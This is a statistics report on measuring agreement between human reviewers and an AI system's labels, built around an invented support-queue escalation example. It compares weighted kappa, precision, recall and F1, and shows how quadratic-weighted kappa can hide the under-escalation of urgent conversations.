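# Measuring agreement between human reviewers and AI labels: weighted kappa, Matthews correlation and macro-F1

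## What is compared when people check an AI system's labels

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which two or more raters, who can be people or machines, give the same labels to the same items when working separately. Psychologists and doctors have long measured it to find out whether a diagnosis or a rating depends on who makes it. People now use the same statistics to check AI systems that sort conversations, incident reports or transcripts. People label a sample, the AI system labels the same sample, and a statistic summarizes in one number how well the two sets of labels match.

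People checking an AI system's labels commonly use quadratic-weighted kappa for ordered labels, Matthews correlation for unordered ones, and macro-F1 when rare categories matter. Jacob Cohen introduced the original kappa in 1960 for two human raters sorting items into unordered categories (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, *Beyond kappa*, 1999). His *Weighted kappa* (1968) extended it to treat some disagreements as more serious than others. Matthews correlation comes from biochemistry. Matthews's *Comparison of the predicted and observed secondary structure of T4 phage lysozyme* (1975) used it to score predictions of a protein's structure.

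### The running case

The calculations in this report use an invented example with invented figures. A company uses an AI system to sort its customer-support conversations and wants to know whether it can rely on the labels. It samples 200 conversations, each of which gets an escalation level (0 for no action, 1 for logging, 2 for human review within a day, 3 for an immediate human response) and a category (general, privacy or self-harm). Three reviewers label all 200 without seeing the AI's labels or each other's. When they disagree, they settle on one label through discussion or ask another expert to decide, which is called adjudication. The company treats the final label, called the reference label, as correct when scoring the AI.

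An agreement table counts how often one rater gave label *i* while the other gave label *j*. When one of the two is the reference, the usual name is a confusion matrix. For the escalation levels, with the reference in the rows and the AI in the columns, it looks like this:

| Reference level | AI: 0 | AI: 1 | AI: 2 | AI: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no action | 108 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 120 |
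| 1, log | 9 | 34 | 6 | 1 | 50 |
| 2, review within a day | 2 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| 3, immediate response | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 49 | 22 | 9 | 200 |

And for the categories:

| Reference category | AI: general | AI: privacy | AI: self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 154 | 5 | 1 | 160 |
| Privacy | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Self-harm | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 164 | 29 | 7 | 200 |

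Matches lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The row and column totals, called the marginal distributions, show how often each rater uses each label. The AI used "self-harm" 7 times and the reference used it 10 times, so the totals alone show that the AI uses this label too rarely. Prevalence is the share of items that carry a label in the reference, so the prevalence of self-harm here is 10 in 200, or 5%.

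The two tables hold different kinds of label. Escalation levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. Moving from 0 to 1 adds a log entry, while moving from 2 to 3 means that somebody drops other work. Categories have no order; "privacy" is no nearer to "self-harm" than "general" is. Errors in escalation level can be larger or smaller, but a count of mismatches treats them alike. In the first table, it would count the conversation that needed an immediate response and got level 0 the same as each of the two that needed one and got level 2.

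Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, want evaluators to identify what kind of label they have before choosing a statistic. For ordinal scores, they prefer a weighted kappa, which gives larger disagreements more weight. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) takes this approach to validating an AI judge, reporting raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, with quadratic weights in the kappa for the one ordinal score.

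### Agreement, association and accuracy

Two raters agree when they give the same label to the same item. Their labels are associated when a high label from one tends to go with a high label from the other. Labels can be perfectly associated without any agreement, as Tinsley and Weiss (1975) show with a constructed example in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*. Three judges rate the empathy of ten counsellors on a nine-point scale. One judge's ratings run from 1 to 5, a second judge's are always two points higher, and the third's are two points higher again. No two judges ever give a counsellor the same rating, yet all three put the counsellors in the same order. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure of consistency between raters, is 1.00 for these ratings if the analyst ignores the differences between the judges' averages and 0.18 if the analyst counts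 them as error.

Whether the offset matters depends on how people use the ratings. Someone who only wants to rank counsellors can ignore it, but it matters for escalation levels because each level triggers a fixed response. Suppose an AI system rated each of the 80 conversations with reference levels 1 to 3 exactly one level too low. On those conversations, its correlation with the reference would be 1 and its agreement would be 0, and ten people who needed an immediate response would wait up to a day. Giving an item a lower level than the reference does is called under-escalation, and a correlation can fail to detect it at all.

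Ratings can also be close together but only weakly correlated. In another example from Tinsley and Weiss, the judges mostly choose 4 or 5, so there is little variation for their ratings to share. The same will happen in a support queue where almost every item is at level 0.

Some evaluators use association only as a first filter. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tests language models as graders of answers that other AI systems draw from retrieved documents, first checks whether a model's scores correlate with the average human score. It then computes Cohen's kappa between the model and each human separately, and compares the average with the 0.801 that the humans reach among themselves. The correlation check rules out graders that are no use, but a grader that passes it may still be too lenient throughout. This problem largely disappears with unordered categories, because a rater can't be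 consistently too high or too low when the categories have no order.

Accuracy is agreement with a label that people have reason to treat as correct. The AI's 160 matches in the escalation table count as 80% accuracy because the rows hold the reference labels. If the rows held one reviewer's labels instead, the calculation would be the same, but the 80% would measure agreement between two fallible raters. Guidance from the FDA, the US agency that oversees diagnostic devices, separates comparison with a reference standard from comparison with any other method, and the choice determines which performance measures a manufacturer may print on a test's label.

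No laboratory test can settle a question like "does this conversation concern self-harm?", so the AI system's labels are compared with human judgments, and the score can depend heavily on how those judgments are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical text, describes one AI judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%. Agreeing with at least one expert is easier because each additional expert who dissents gives the judge another chance at a match. A consensus can also be consistently wrong. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement among annotators who are not measuring what they set out to measure.

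### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It is worth reporting, but it can be high by chance when both raters use one label most of the time. If two raters each flag 10% of items at random, without reading them, both flag an item with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both leave it unflagged with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they agree on 82% of items on average.

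Raw agreement can be the same for an observer who shares some of another's judgment and one who exercises none. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows this with four observers and 100 subjects. Observer A answers "yes" 20 times and "no" 80 times. Observer B matches A on 10 of the yeses and 70 of the noes, so they agree on 80% of subjects. Observer C always answers "no" and also agrees with A on 80%. Observer D's answers are statistically independent of A's but still match on 68%.

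The running case has the same problem. The AI matches the reference category on 184 of 200 conversations, or 92%. A system that labeled every conversation "general" would match on 160, or 80%, and would miss every conversation about self-harm.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa starts from the agreement that the raters' habits would produce by themselves. Chance agreement is what one would expect if two raters kept their marginal distributions but labelled independently. To find it, multiply the two raters' shares for each label and add up the products. Then

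κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of κ is the observed agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. For the two raters who each flag 10% of items, chance agreement is 0.82, so the denominator is 0.18. If they read the items and agree on 94% of them, the numerator is 0.12 and κ is 0.12 / 0.18, or about 0.67.

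Bland calculates κ from a study in which researchers asked 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren, once by questionnaire and once by interview, whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. Sixty-one answered "yes" both times and 25 answered "no" both times, so observed agreement is 0.915. Chance agreement from the marginal distributions is 0.572, so κ = (0.915 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.801. In the running case, chance agreement on the category is 0.68 and κ is 0.75. For the escalation levels, chance agreement is only 0.43, because the reference labels are spread more widely, and κ is 0.65. This κ counts every mismatch equally, whatever its size.

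A κ of 1 means that the raters agree on everything. A κ of 0 means that they agree exactly as often as independent raters who used each label at the same rates would. Bland's observers C and D both have a κ of 0, while B has 0.375. Negative values mean less agreement than that expected by chance, as when one rater tends to answer "yes" where the other answers "no". The minimum is −1, which two raters reach only if they each split the items evenly between the same two labels and never match. Many papers describe intermediate values with adjectives from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Bland reproduces the scale but treats it as only a guide, because how much agreement is enough depends on the use.

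There is a further reason to distrust fixed adjectives. κ depends on prevalence as well as on the raters' skill. Bland gives a formula for two observers who are each correct with probability *q*, whatever the true answer, when a share *p* of subjects are true yeses:

κ = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

Two observers who are each right 95% of the time have a κ of 0.81 when half the subjects are true yeses. When only 5% are, as with self-harm in the running case, κ drops to 0.45, although their accuracy and their raw agreement of 90.5% are unchanged. The drop reflects a real difference, though users of kappa often complain about it, as Bland notes. At 5% prevalence, half of each observer's yeses are false alarms, so a "yes" from either of them is much weaker evidence than it is at 50%.

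Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely when one label is rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of annotations, but κ was 0.067 because nearly everything was labelled "correct". Those figures imply chance agreement of about 92%. The paper relies instead on PABAK, a variant of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% for two labels regardless of how often raters use them, which gives 0.853. It also reports 95.7% agreement between its AI pipeline and the experts, and concludes that the pipeline's quality is comparable to theirs. That may be true, but percent agreement can't establish it when one label is so rare. If the experts used the rarer label at similar rates, its share was near 4%, and a pipeline that always output "correct" would have matched them on roughly 96% of items.

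Smaller gaps between raw agreement and κ are common. One dataset in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* has a raw agreement of 0.80 and a κ of 0.59. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025), three language models annotated the same material using identical prompts. Their average κ was 0.118, even though percentage agreement was high on one annotation category.

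The closest published parallel to the running case is probably *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), in which language models judged chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Against a human consensus, κ was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On single criteria, it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The researchers chose κ over F1 because they considered it suitable for imbalanced classes. This is only partly right, because although κ gives no credit for agreement that comes only from a shared preference for the common label, James lists it among the measures most sensitive to imbalance, and the formula above confirms this. A low κ on one criterion may therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the problem is rare, and the agreement table is needed to determine which.

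### Precision, recall and F1 for one class

Kappa summarises the whole table. Often the company will care about one label in particular, and then it helps to collapse the table to that label against everything else:

| | AI: self-harm | AI: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: self-harm | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reference: other | 1 | 189 | 190 |
| Total | 7 | 193 | 200 |

The 6 are true positives (TP), the 4 are false negatives (FN), or misses, and the 1 is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. The remaining 189 are true negatives. Precision is the share of the AI's flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP), here 6 / 7 or 0.86. Recall is the share of real cases that the AI finds, TP / (TP + FN), here 6 / 10 or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

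F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 12 / 17 ≈ 0.71

On the same small table, the AI's accuracy is 195 in 200, or 97.5%, and its F1 is 0.71. A system that never flagged self-harm would have an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 0. The two measures differ because F1 leaves out true negatives, which accuracy includes. Adding a thousand ordinary conversations that the AI correctly leaves unflagged would raise accuracy to 99.6% without changing F1.

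F1 therefore depends on which class is called positive. For "other" in the same table it is 0.99, even though the system missed four conversations that showed distress. F1 also stays the same if misses and false alarms trade places, as Rao and Callison-Burch note, so six hits with four false alarms and one miss would also give 0.71. In a support queue, four false alarms waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while four misses leave four people in distress without a flag, so precision and recall belong in the report beside F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the classes.

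## How quadratic-weighted kappa scores escalation levels

Cohen's kappa ignores the size of an error in escalation level. Quadratic-weighted kappa, or QWK, charges each error by the square of its distance from the reference: 1 for one level, 4 for two levels and 9 for three. It compares the average charge with the average expected by chance:

QWK = 1 − (observed mean squared distance) / (mean squared distance expected by chance)

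Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) is read like Cohen's kappa. A value of 1 means no errors, and 0 means the squared errors are, on average, as large as chance would produce. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of studies in which language models grade essays, found that those studies used QWK more often than any other measure.

### A worked example

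The company now draws a second sample of 200 conversations, and the calculations below use it. These figures are invented too. The human reference is in the rows and the AI in the columns:

| Reference level | AI: 0 | AI: 1 | AI: 2 | AI: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no action | 120 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 130 |
| 1, log | 10 | 22 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| 2, review within a day | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
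| 3, immediate response | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 134 | 36 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

The AI matches the reference on 158 conversations, so exact agreement is 0.79. To get the observed mean squared distance, sort all 200 conversations by how far apart the two labels are:

| Distance in levels | Conversations | Charge for each | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 158 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 34 | 1 | 34 |
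| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| All | 200 | | 76 |

The mean penalty is 76 / 200 = 0.38. Almost a quarter of the total penalty comes from the two conversations that needed an immediate response and got level 0.

The chance term uses the row and column totals, as it does for Cohen's kappa. The reference puts 5% of conversations at level 3 and the AI puts 67% at level 0, so independent raters with these habits would produce that combination on 0.05 × 0.67 = 3.35% of conversations, each with a charge of 9. Doing the same for all 16 cells and adding up gives 1.497. Therefore

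QWK = 1 − 0.38 / 1.497 = 0.75

The same calculation on the company's first sample gives 0.78.

Unweighted kappa for the second sample is only 0.59. QWK is higher because it gives large errors more weight, and the AI avoids large errors much better than small ones relative to chance. Independent raters would make about 60 one-level errors, 30 two-level errors and 13 three-level errors, while the AI makes 34, 6 and 2. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, proves that a comparison of this kind determines the order of the kappa values for three-level scales. In one of the paper's tables, two raters graded 1,734 samples as negative, low positive or high positive, with an unweighted kappa of 0.68 and a QWK of 0.83. Warrens found only one published three-level table in which the order was reversed.

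### The usual notation

Papers and software usually define QWK with a table of weights. In the version that *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives as standard, the weight for a conversation that one rater puts at level *i* and the other at level *j*, on a scale with *k* levels, is

w(i, j) = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

and

QWK = 1 − Σ w(i, j) × observed count(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) × expected count(i, j)

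with both sums running over every cell of the table. This is the same statistic as before. The divisor (k − 1)² appears in every term above and below the line, so it cancels, as does the number of conversations. With four levels the divisor is 9. It turns 0.38 into 0.042 and 1.497 into 0.166, and their ratio stays at 0.25.

The divisor is still useful because it gives the largest possible error a weight of 1, so 1 − w can serve as partial credit: 1 for a match, 0.89 for a one-level error, 0.56 for a two-level error and 0 for a three-level error. The AI's average credit on the second sample is 0.958, and the average expected by chance is 0.834. Putting these into the formula for Cohen's kappa gives (0.958 − 0.834) / (1 − 0.834), which is 0.75 again.

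Some researchers report the average credit without the chance correction. *Exposía* (2026), which studies how people and language models assess students' research proposals and peer feedback, does so on the grounds that chance-corrected measures can mislead when a few scores dominate. But the average credit is hard to interpret without a baseline. The company's AI gets 0.96, while a system that labelled every conversation 0 would get 0.88, even though its QWK would be 0. *Exposía* partly makes up for the missing baseline by also reporting a chance-corrected coefficient, a correlation and the difference between the raters' averages.

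### What the chance term is made of

The 16-cell sum has a shortcut, which also explains how QWK relates to several older statistics. Call the reference level X and the AI's level Y. Write m for a rater's mean level and s² for the variance of that rater's levels. If the raters are independent, the average of X × Y is the product of the two means, so the expected squared distance is

E(X − Y)² = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2 m_X m_Y

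Since E(X²) = s_X² + m_X², and likewise for Y, this becomes

E(X − Y)² = s_X² + s_Y² + (m_X − m_Y)²

The chance term therefore equals the sum of the two raters' variances and the squared difference of their means. In the second sample, the reference has a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.7475, and the AI has a mean of 0.53 and a variance of 0.7491. Adding 0.7475, 0.7491 and 0.02² gives 1.497, as before.

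Real raters are not independent, and the observed mean squared distance is smaller than the chance term by twice the covariance of their labels, s_XY. The covariance measures how far the two raters go above and below their own averages together. Substituting this into the definition gives

QWK = 2 s_XY / (s_X² + s_Y² + (m_X − m_Y)²)

In the second sample the covariance is 0.5585, and 1.117 / 1.497 is 0.75.

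Statisticians call this last formula the concordance correlation coefficient when the measurements are continuous, such as blood pressure. Lawrence Lin introduced it in 1989 to test whether two methods of measurement give the same readings. Yang and Chinchilli (2011), in *Fixed-Effects Modeling of Cohen’s Weighted Kappa for Bivariate Multinomial Data*, note that the coefficient reduces to kappa with quadratic weights when the data are ordinal.

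The intraclass correlation divides the variation in a set of ratings into real differences between the items, differences between the raters' averages, and a remainder. It reports the items' share. Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that for large samples QWK equals the version of the intraclass correlation that counts a difference between the raters' averages as error. For small samples the two differ slightly, because the usual sample variances divide by n − 1 instead of n. Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen’s Weighted Kappa*, says Fleiss and Cohen's result is why quadratic weights became the usual choice for ordinal scales.

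Reporting QWK beside this version of the intraclass correlation therefore adds little. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, gives both for 30 pairs of scores from a language model and a clinician. Neither result can corroborate the other, because the two statistics measure nearly the same thing.

### Why a consistent offset lowers QWK

Pearson correlation divides the same covariance by s_X × s_Y. This divisor doesn't include the means, so a consistent offset leaves the correlation unchanged. In QWK, an offset adds to the squared difference of the means and lowers the result.

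Suppose an AI system labels every conversation one level too high. This is possible only where the reference label is 0, 1 or 2, so the example uses the 190 such conversations in the second sample. Pearson correlation is 1. Each rater's variance is 0.454, the means differ by 1 and every squared distance is 1, so QWK is 1 − 1 / (0.454 + 0.454 + 1) = 0.48. This is a large penalty for the one-level shift, although 0.48 may still seem high for labels that never match the reference.

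de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, put the coefficients in order. QWK is never higher than a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores the raters' averages, and that version is never higher than Pearson correlation. The gap between the two correlations comes from unequal variances, and the gap down to QWK comes from unequal means. In one of their examples, two observers rate the same teacher on 35 items with a four-point scale. One observer gives the top mark to 31% of the items and the other to 11%. Pearson correlation is 0.83, the intraclass correlation is 0.81 and QWK is 0.77.

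Small differences between two raters' average scores have little effect on QWK. De Raadt and colleagues also simulated pairs of raters who scored 200 items on a five-point scale, with an underlying correlation of 0.8 and one rater's average half a standard deviation above the other's. QWK stayed within 0.10 of the Pearson correlation in 9,200 of 10,000 runs. A company that wants to know whether its AI system leans high or low should therefore compare the two mean levels directly, which here are 0.55 and 0.53.

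### When squared distances suit the task

QWK suits labels that have an order. Someone could number unordered categories, such as general, privacy and self-harm, from 0 to 2 and compute QWK, but the result would depend on the numbering.

Squaring the distances makes a two-level error count four times as much as a one-level error, and a three-level error nine times as much. The company can check whether these weights match its priorities by asking the people who run the support queue if they would accept four one-level errors to avoid one two-level error. If they consider that roughly an even trade, squared distances are reasonable.

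Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) may not reflect how serious an error is, because the steps between the company's escalation levels aren't equal. QWK gives the same penalty of 1 to a missed log entry and to a level 2 label on a conversation that needed an immediate response, since both are one level off.

The last condition is that errors in both directions are about equally serious. Swapping the table's rows and columns turns every under-escalation into an over-escalation of the same size but leaves QWK unchanged. This symmetry is usually fine for two teachers marking essays, since neither is the reference, but it is doubtful for a support queue, because over-escalation mostly takes up reviewers' time.

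### Linear weights

Linear-weighted kappa weights each error by its distance instead of its squared distance, so errors of one, two and three levels count as 1, 2 and 3 rather than 1, 4 and 9. In the second sample, the observed mean distance is 52 / 200 = 0.26 and the mean distance expected by chance is 0.799, so linear-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.26 / 0.799 = 0.67.

This version has an interpretation that is useful for escalation levels. As *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) explains, it is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas that result from merging neighbouring levels until only two groups remain. Four levels can be cut in two at three places, and each cut corresponds to a decision that the company makes:

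| Decision | Levels compared | Conversations on different sides | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do anything at all? | 0 against 1–3 | 24 | 0.73 |
| Does a person look at it? | 0–1 against 2–3 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Does someone respond at once? | 0–2 against 3 | 8 | 0.58 |

The average weights each kappa by the disagreement expected by chance at its cut, so the top row gets 56% of the weight. The average of 0.67 therefore mostly reflects how well the AI separates level 0 from the rest. Agreement is weaker on the two decisions that involve people.

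Linear weights are a common choice for short scales. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) used them to check an automatic scorer that marked language models' answers about cancer treatment as correct, partial or incorrect. The scorer's linear-weighted kappa was 0.94 against one oncologist and 0.79 against the other. Such figures aren't directly comparable with a QWK from another study, because the same labels usually score higher with squared weights. In simulations by de Raadt and colleagues, the linear and quadratic versions differed by more than 0.10 in every run where the underlying correlation was high.

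The gap is larger still in a check on human annotators in *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026), which introduces a system for detecting poor peer reviews written by language models. Two annotators independently scored the quality of 90 such reviews on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to 52 reviews (57.8%) and differed by one point on 35 and by two points on 3, so 96.7% of the paired scores were within one point. QWK was 0.73 and linear-weighted kappa was 0.56.

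The annotators' QWK of 0.73 is close to the 0.75 in the company's second sample, although exact agreement in that sample is 79%. The mean squared distance between the annotators is 47 / 90, or 0.52, which is worse than the company's 0.38. But their QWK implies a chance term of about 1.9, against 1.5 for the company, because they spread their scores more widely. The same amount of disagreement lowers QWK less when the chance term is larger. Linear weights penalize the annotators more because nearly all their disagreements are one point wide, and squaring gives one-point errors less weight relative to larger ones.

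Whether those one-point differences matter depends on where they fall on the scale. Duan and Li treat a review as deficient if it scores below 4. In 14 of their 38 disagreements, the annotators differed on whether the review was deficient, and kappa for that two-way split was 0.64. QWK gives a disagreement between 3 and 4 the same penalty as one between 4 and 5, even though only the first changes whether a review counts as deficient.

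### Custom weights

Weighted kappa doesn't require linear or squared distances. Cohen designed it to let researchers set a separate weight for every kind of disagreement, and several schemes exist for scales with unequal steps. Domenic Cicchetti proposed one in 1976 for scales whose lowest level means that something is absent. On a three-level scale, the step from absent to present counts as 2 and the next step counts as 1. Another scheme gives each level a score and squares the differences between the scores. If the company scored its levels 0, 1, 3 and 6, the steps would grow towards the urgent end.

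Applied to the second sample, with Cicchetti's idea extended to four levels, the schemes give these values:

| Weights | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Every error costs the same | 0.59 |
| Linear | 0.67 |
| Linear, with the step from 0 to 1 costing double | 0.70 |
| Squared differences between scores 0, 1, 3 and 6 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic, with under-escalation costing double | 0.73 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 |

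Every row of the table uses the same labels. Someone who sees the table before choosing the weights can pick the ones that give the result they want, so the company should choose the weights before the reviewers start and report them next to the kappa value.

*A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* notes that reporting guidelines recommend kappa for ordinal scales without saying which weights to use. De Raadt and colleagues cite a 2000 text by Tinsley and Weiss that advises against both linear and quadratic kappa, partly because studies with different weights aren't comparable. Custom weights can also be inconsistent. Italy's national research assessment used them in a weighted kappa that compared ratings based on citation data with peer reviewers' ratings of the same articles. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (2018) calls the selection of weights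 "completely subjective" and points out that a gap of two categories had a weight of 0.5 between the first and third categories but 0.2 between the second and fourth.

Emergency medicine has the closest parallel to escalation levels, because triage nurses also sort cases by urgency and underrating urgency is the dangerous error. *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014) compared nurses' ratings of written cases with reference answers and found that 77.5% were correct. Unweighted kappa was 0.72, linear weighted kappa was 0.84 and QWK was 0.92, while weights designed for triage gave 0.79. For cases at the second most urgent level, the nurses were wrong 37.8% of the time, and 99.2% of those errors rated the case as less urgent than it was. The study concluded that the usual weighted kappas had hidden clinically significant errors behind a "good"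 score. van der Wulp and van Stel (2009), in *Adjusting weigthed kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, also found lower values when the weights reflected how serious each error was. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighted kappa plays down one-category disagreements, which can be serious in triage.

Custom weights, however, do little to expose under-escalation. Doubling the weight on under-escalation moves the company's result only from 0.75 to 0.73, and multiplying it by ten moves the result to 0.72. The AI errs in both directions, and so would independent raters, so a heavier weight raises the disagreement expected by chance almost as fast as the observed disagreement. The table is more informative. It shows that the AI under-escalated 22 conversations and over-escalated 20, and that 2 of the 10 that needed an immediate response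 got no action.

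## Where quadratic-weighted kappa misleads

*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) describes a common rule in automatic essay scoring that accepts a system if its QWK with human scores is at least 0.70. By that rule, the company could start relying on its AI system, which has a QWK of 0.75. But someone who sees only the 0.75 can't tell that two urgent conversations in the second sample got no action.

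### Direction of the errors

QWK treats under-escalation and over-escalation equally, which can hide a large difference between systems. Suppose two AI systems each match the reference on 158 of 200 conversations, as the company's AI does. System A confuses the same pairs of levels as the company's AI, the same number of times each, but all 42 of its errors are under-escalations. System B's table is system A's with the rows and columns swapped, so all its errors are over-escalations.

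| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations under-escalated | 42 | 0 |
| Conversations over-escalated | 0 | 42 |
| Conversations at reference level 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Of these, AI also chose level 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Recall at level 3 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| QWK | 0.75 | 0.75 |

System A misses 8 of the 14 conversations that need an immediate response, and 2 of those 8 get no action. System B finds every urgent conversation but raises 8 false alarms at level 3. The two systems have the same QWK because squaring removes the sign of an error and the chance term doesn't depend on which rater is the reference.

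Comparing average levels would show that system A rates conversations too low overall, with an average of 0.41 against the reference's 0.67. It wouldn't reveal the errors of the company's own AI, which rates routine conversations too high and urgent ones too low. These errors offset each other, so its average is close to the reference's.

The company needs separate rates for under-escalation and over-escalation, each calculated over the conversations where that error is possible. The AI under-escalated 22 of the 70 conversations at reference levels 1 to 3, or 31%, and over-escalated 20 of the 190 at levels 0 to 2, or 11%. Dividing both counts by all 200 conversations would give 11% and 10%, making the AI look about equally prone to both errors.

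The report should give recall at level 3, which is 6 in 10, next to these rates and add that two of the four misses were labeled level 2 and two were labeled level 0.

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared language models with human essay scorers and measured the direction of the models' errors separately from agreement. Strong open-weight models reached a QWK of about 0.6 on overall scores, but on traits such as grammar, the models' scores had a large, stable downward bias. A stable bias is easier to correct than scattered errors, but a developer can't tell from QWK alone which of the two a system has.

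### Easy conversations

Most of the support queue is routine. In the second sample, the AI and the reference agree on level 0 for 120 of the 200 conversations. If the company keeps only the 70 conversations that the reference put at level 1 or above, QWK falls from 0.75 to 0.43.

The AI matched the reference on 120 of the 130 conversations at reference level 0, and its 10 errors there account for only 16 of the 76 points of squared distance in the sample. Without these conversations, the mean squared distance rises from 0.38 to 0.86, even though the AI hasn't become any worse, while the chance term stays at about 1.49. Much of the kappa of 0.75 therefore comes from telling routine conversations from the rest, which is useful but is also the easiest part of the job.

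It would be wrong to call 0.43 the AI's "real" agreement on difficult conversations. Selecting on the reference label removes the 10 conversations that the AI raised from level 0 and keeps the 14 that it lowered to level 0. The AI's labels still cover four levels, while the reference's cover three. Other ways of leaving out the routine conversations give quite different values:

| Conversations kept | Number | QWK |
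|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 0.75 |
| Reference at level 1 or above | 70 | 0.43 |
| AI at level 1 or above | 66 | 0.56 |
| Both at level 1 or above | 56 | 0.61 |
| At least one at level 1 or above | 80 | 0.39 |

The last row drops only the 120 conversations that both raters placed at level 0, so it isolates their effect. Because the raters agree on these conversations, the total squared distance is 76 with or without them. But including them raises the total expected by chance from about 125 to about 299, which raises QWK because QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the observed total to the expected one. Adding another 1,000 such conversations would raise QWK only to 0.81, and no number could raise it above 0.82.

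When one level dominates, QWK depends almost entirely on the few items outside it. Doewes and colleagues give an example in which two raters score 1,000 essays and differ on only four, yet QWK is 0.49. Both raters gave 995 of the essays a 9, and doubling the number of those essays would leave QWK at 0.49. The result therefore reflects the other five essays, though a reader who sees a sample size of 1,000 would assume otherwise.

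A company that publishes a QWK should say how many items both raters put at the commonest level. It should also avoid comparing a QWK from its ordinary queue with one from a collection of hard cases. The mean squared distance at each reference level is a useful addition, because it needs no chance term and doesn't change when the mix of conversations does:

| Reference level | Conversations | Mean squared distance |
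|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.00 |

Part of the rise in error comes from the scale itself, because a label can be off by three levels at level 3 but by at most two at level 1 or 2. Still, the AI is least accurate at level 3, where accuracy matters most.

### Agreement in the middle of the scale

On some scales, QWK takes no account at all of how often the raters agree on the middle level. Suppose two raters use three levels and produce this table, where *e* is the number of items that both put in the middle:

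| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | *e* | 5 |
| High | 0 | 5 | 20 |

QWK is 0.80 whatever *e* is, while the other measures respond to it:

| *e* | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear-weighted kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 940 | 98% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

In the top row the raters never once agree on what belongs in the middle.

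Warrens (2012) proved the general result in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*. It holds for any scale with an odd number of levels, provided one rater uses the lowest level as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on. The other rater can use the levels in any proportion.

The reason lies in the chance term. Multiplied by the number of items, it can be written as

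n × E(X − Y)² = Σ(X − m_X)² + Σ(Y − m_X)²

where X and Y are the two raters' levels, m_X is the first rater's mean and the sums run over all the items. If the first rater's totals are mirrored in the way Warrens requires, m_X is exactly the middle level. An item that both raters put there adds nothing to either sum. It adds nothing to the observed squared distance either, so QWK doesn't move.

This argument holds whenever one rater's mean falls exactly on the level where the two agree. Mirrored totals guarantee that on a scale with an odd number of levels, but it can also happen on a scale with four. An agreement close to the mean still has little effect on QWK. Suppose the company added 20 conversations to its second sample and the AI matched the reference on every one. QWK would stay at 0.75 if all 20 were at level 1, rise to 0.80 if they were at level 2, and rise to 0.85 if they were at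 level 3.

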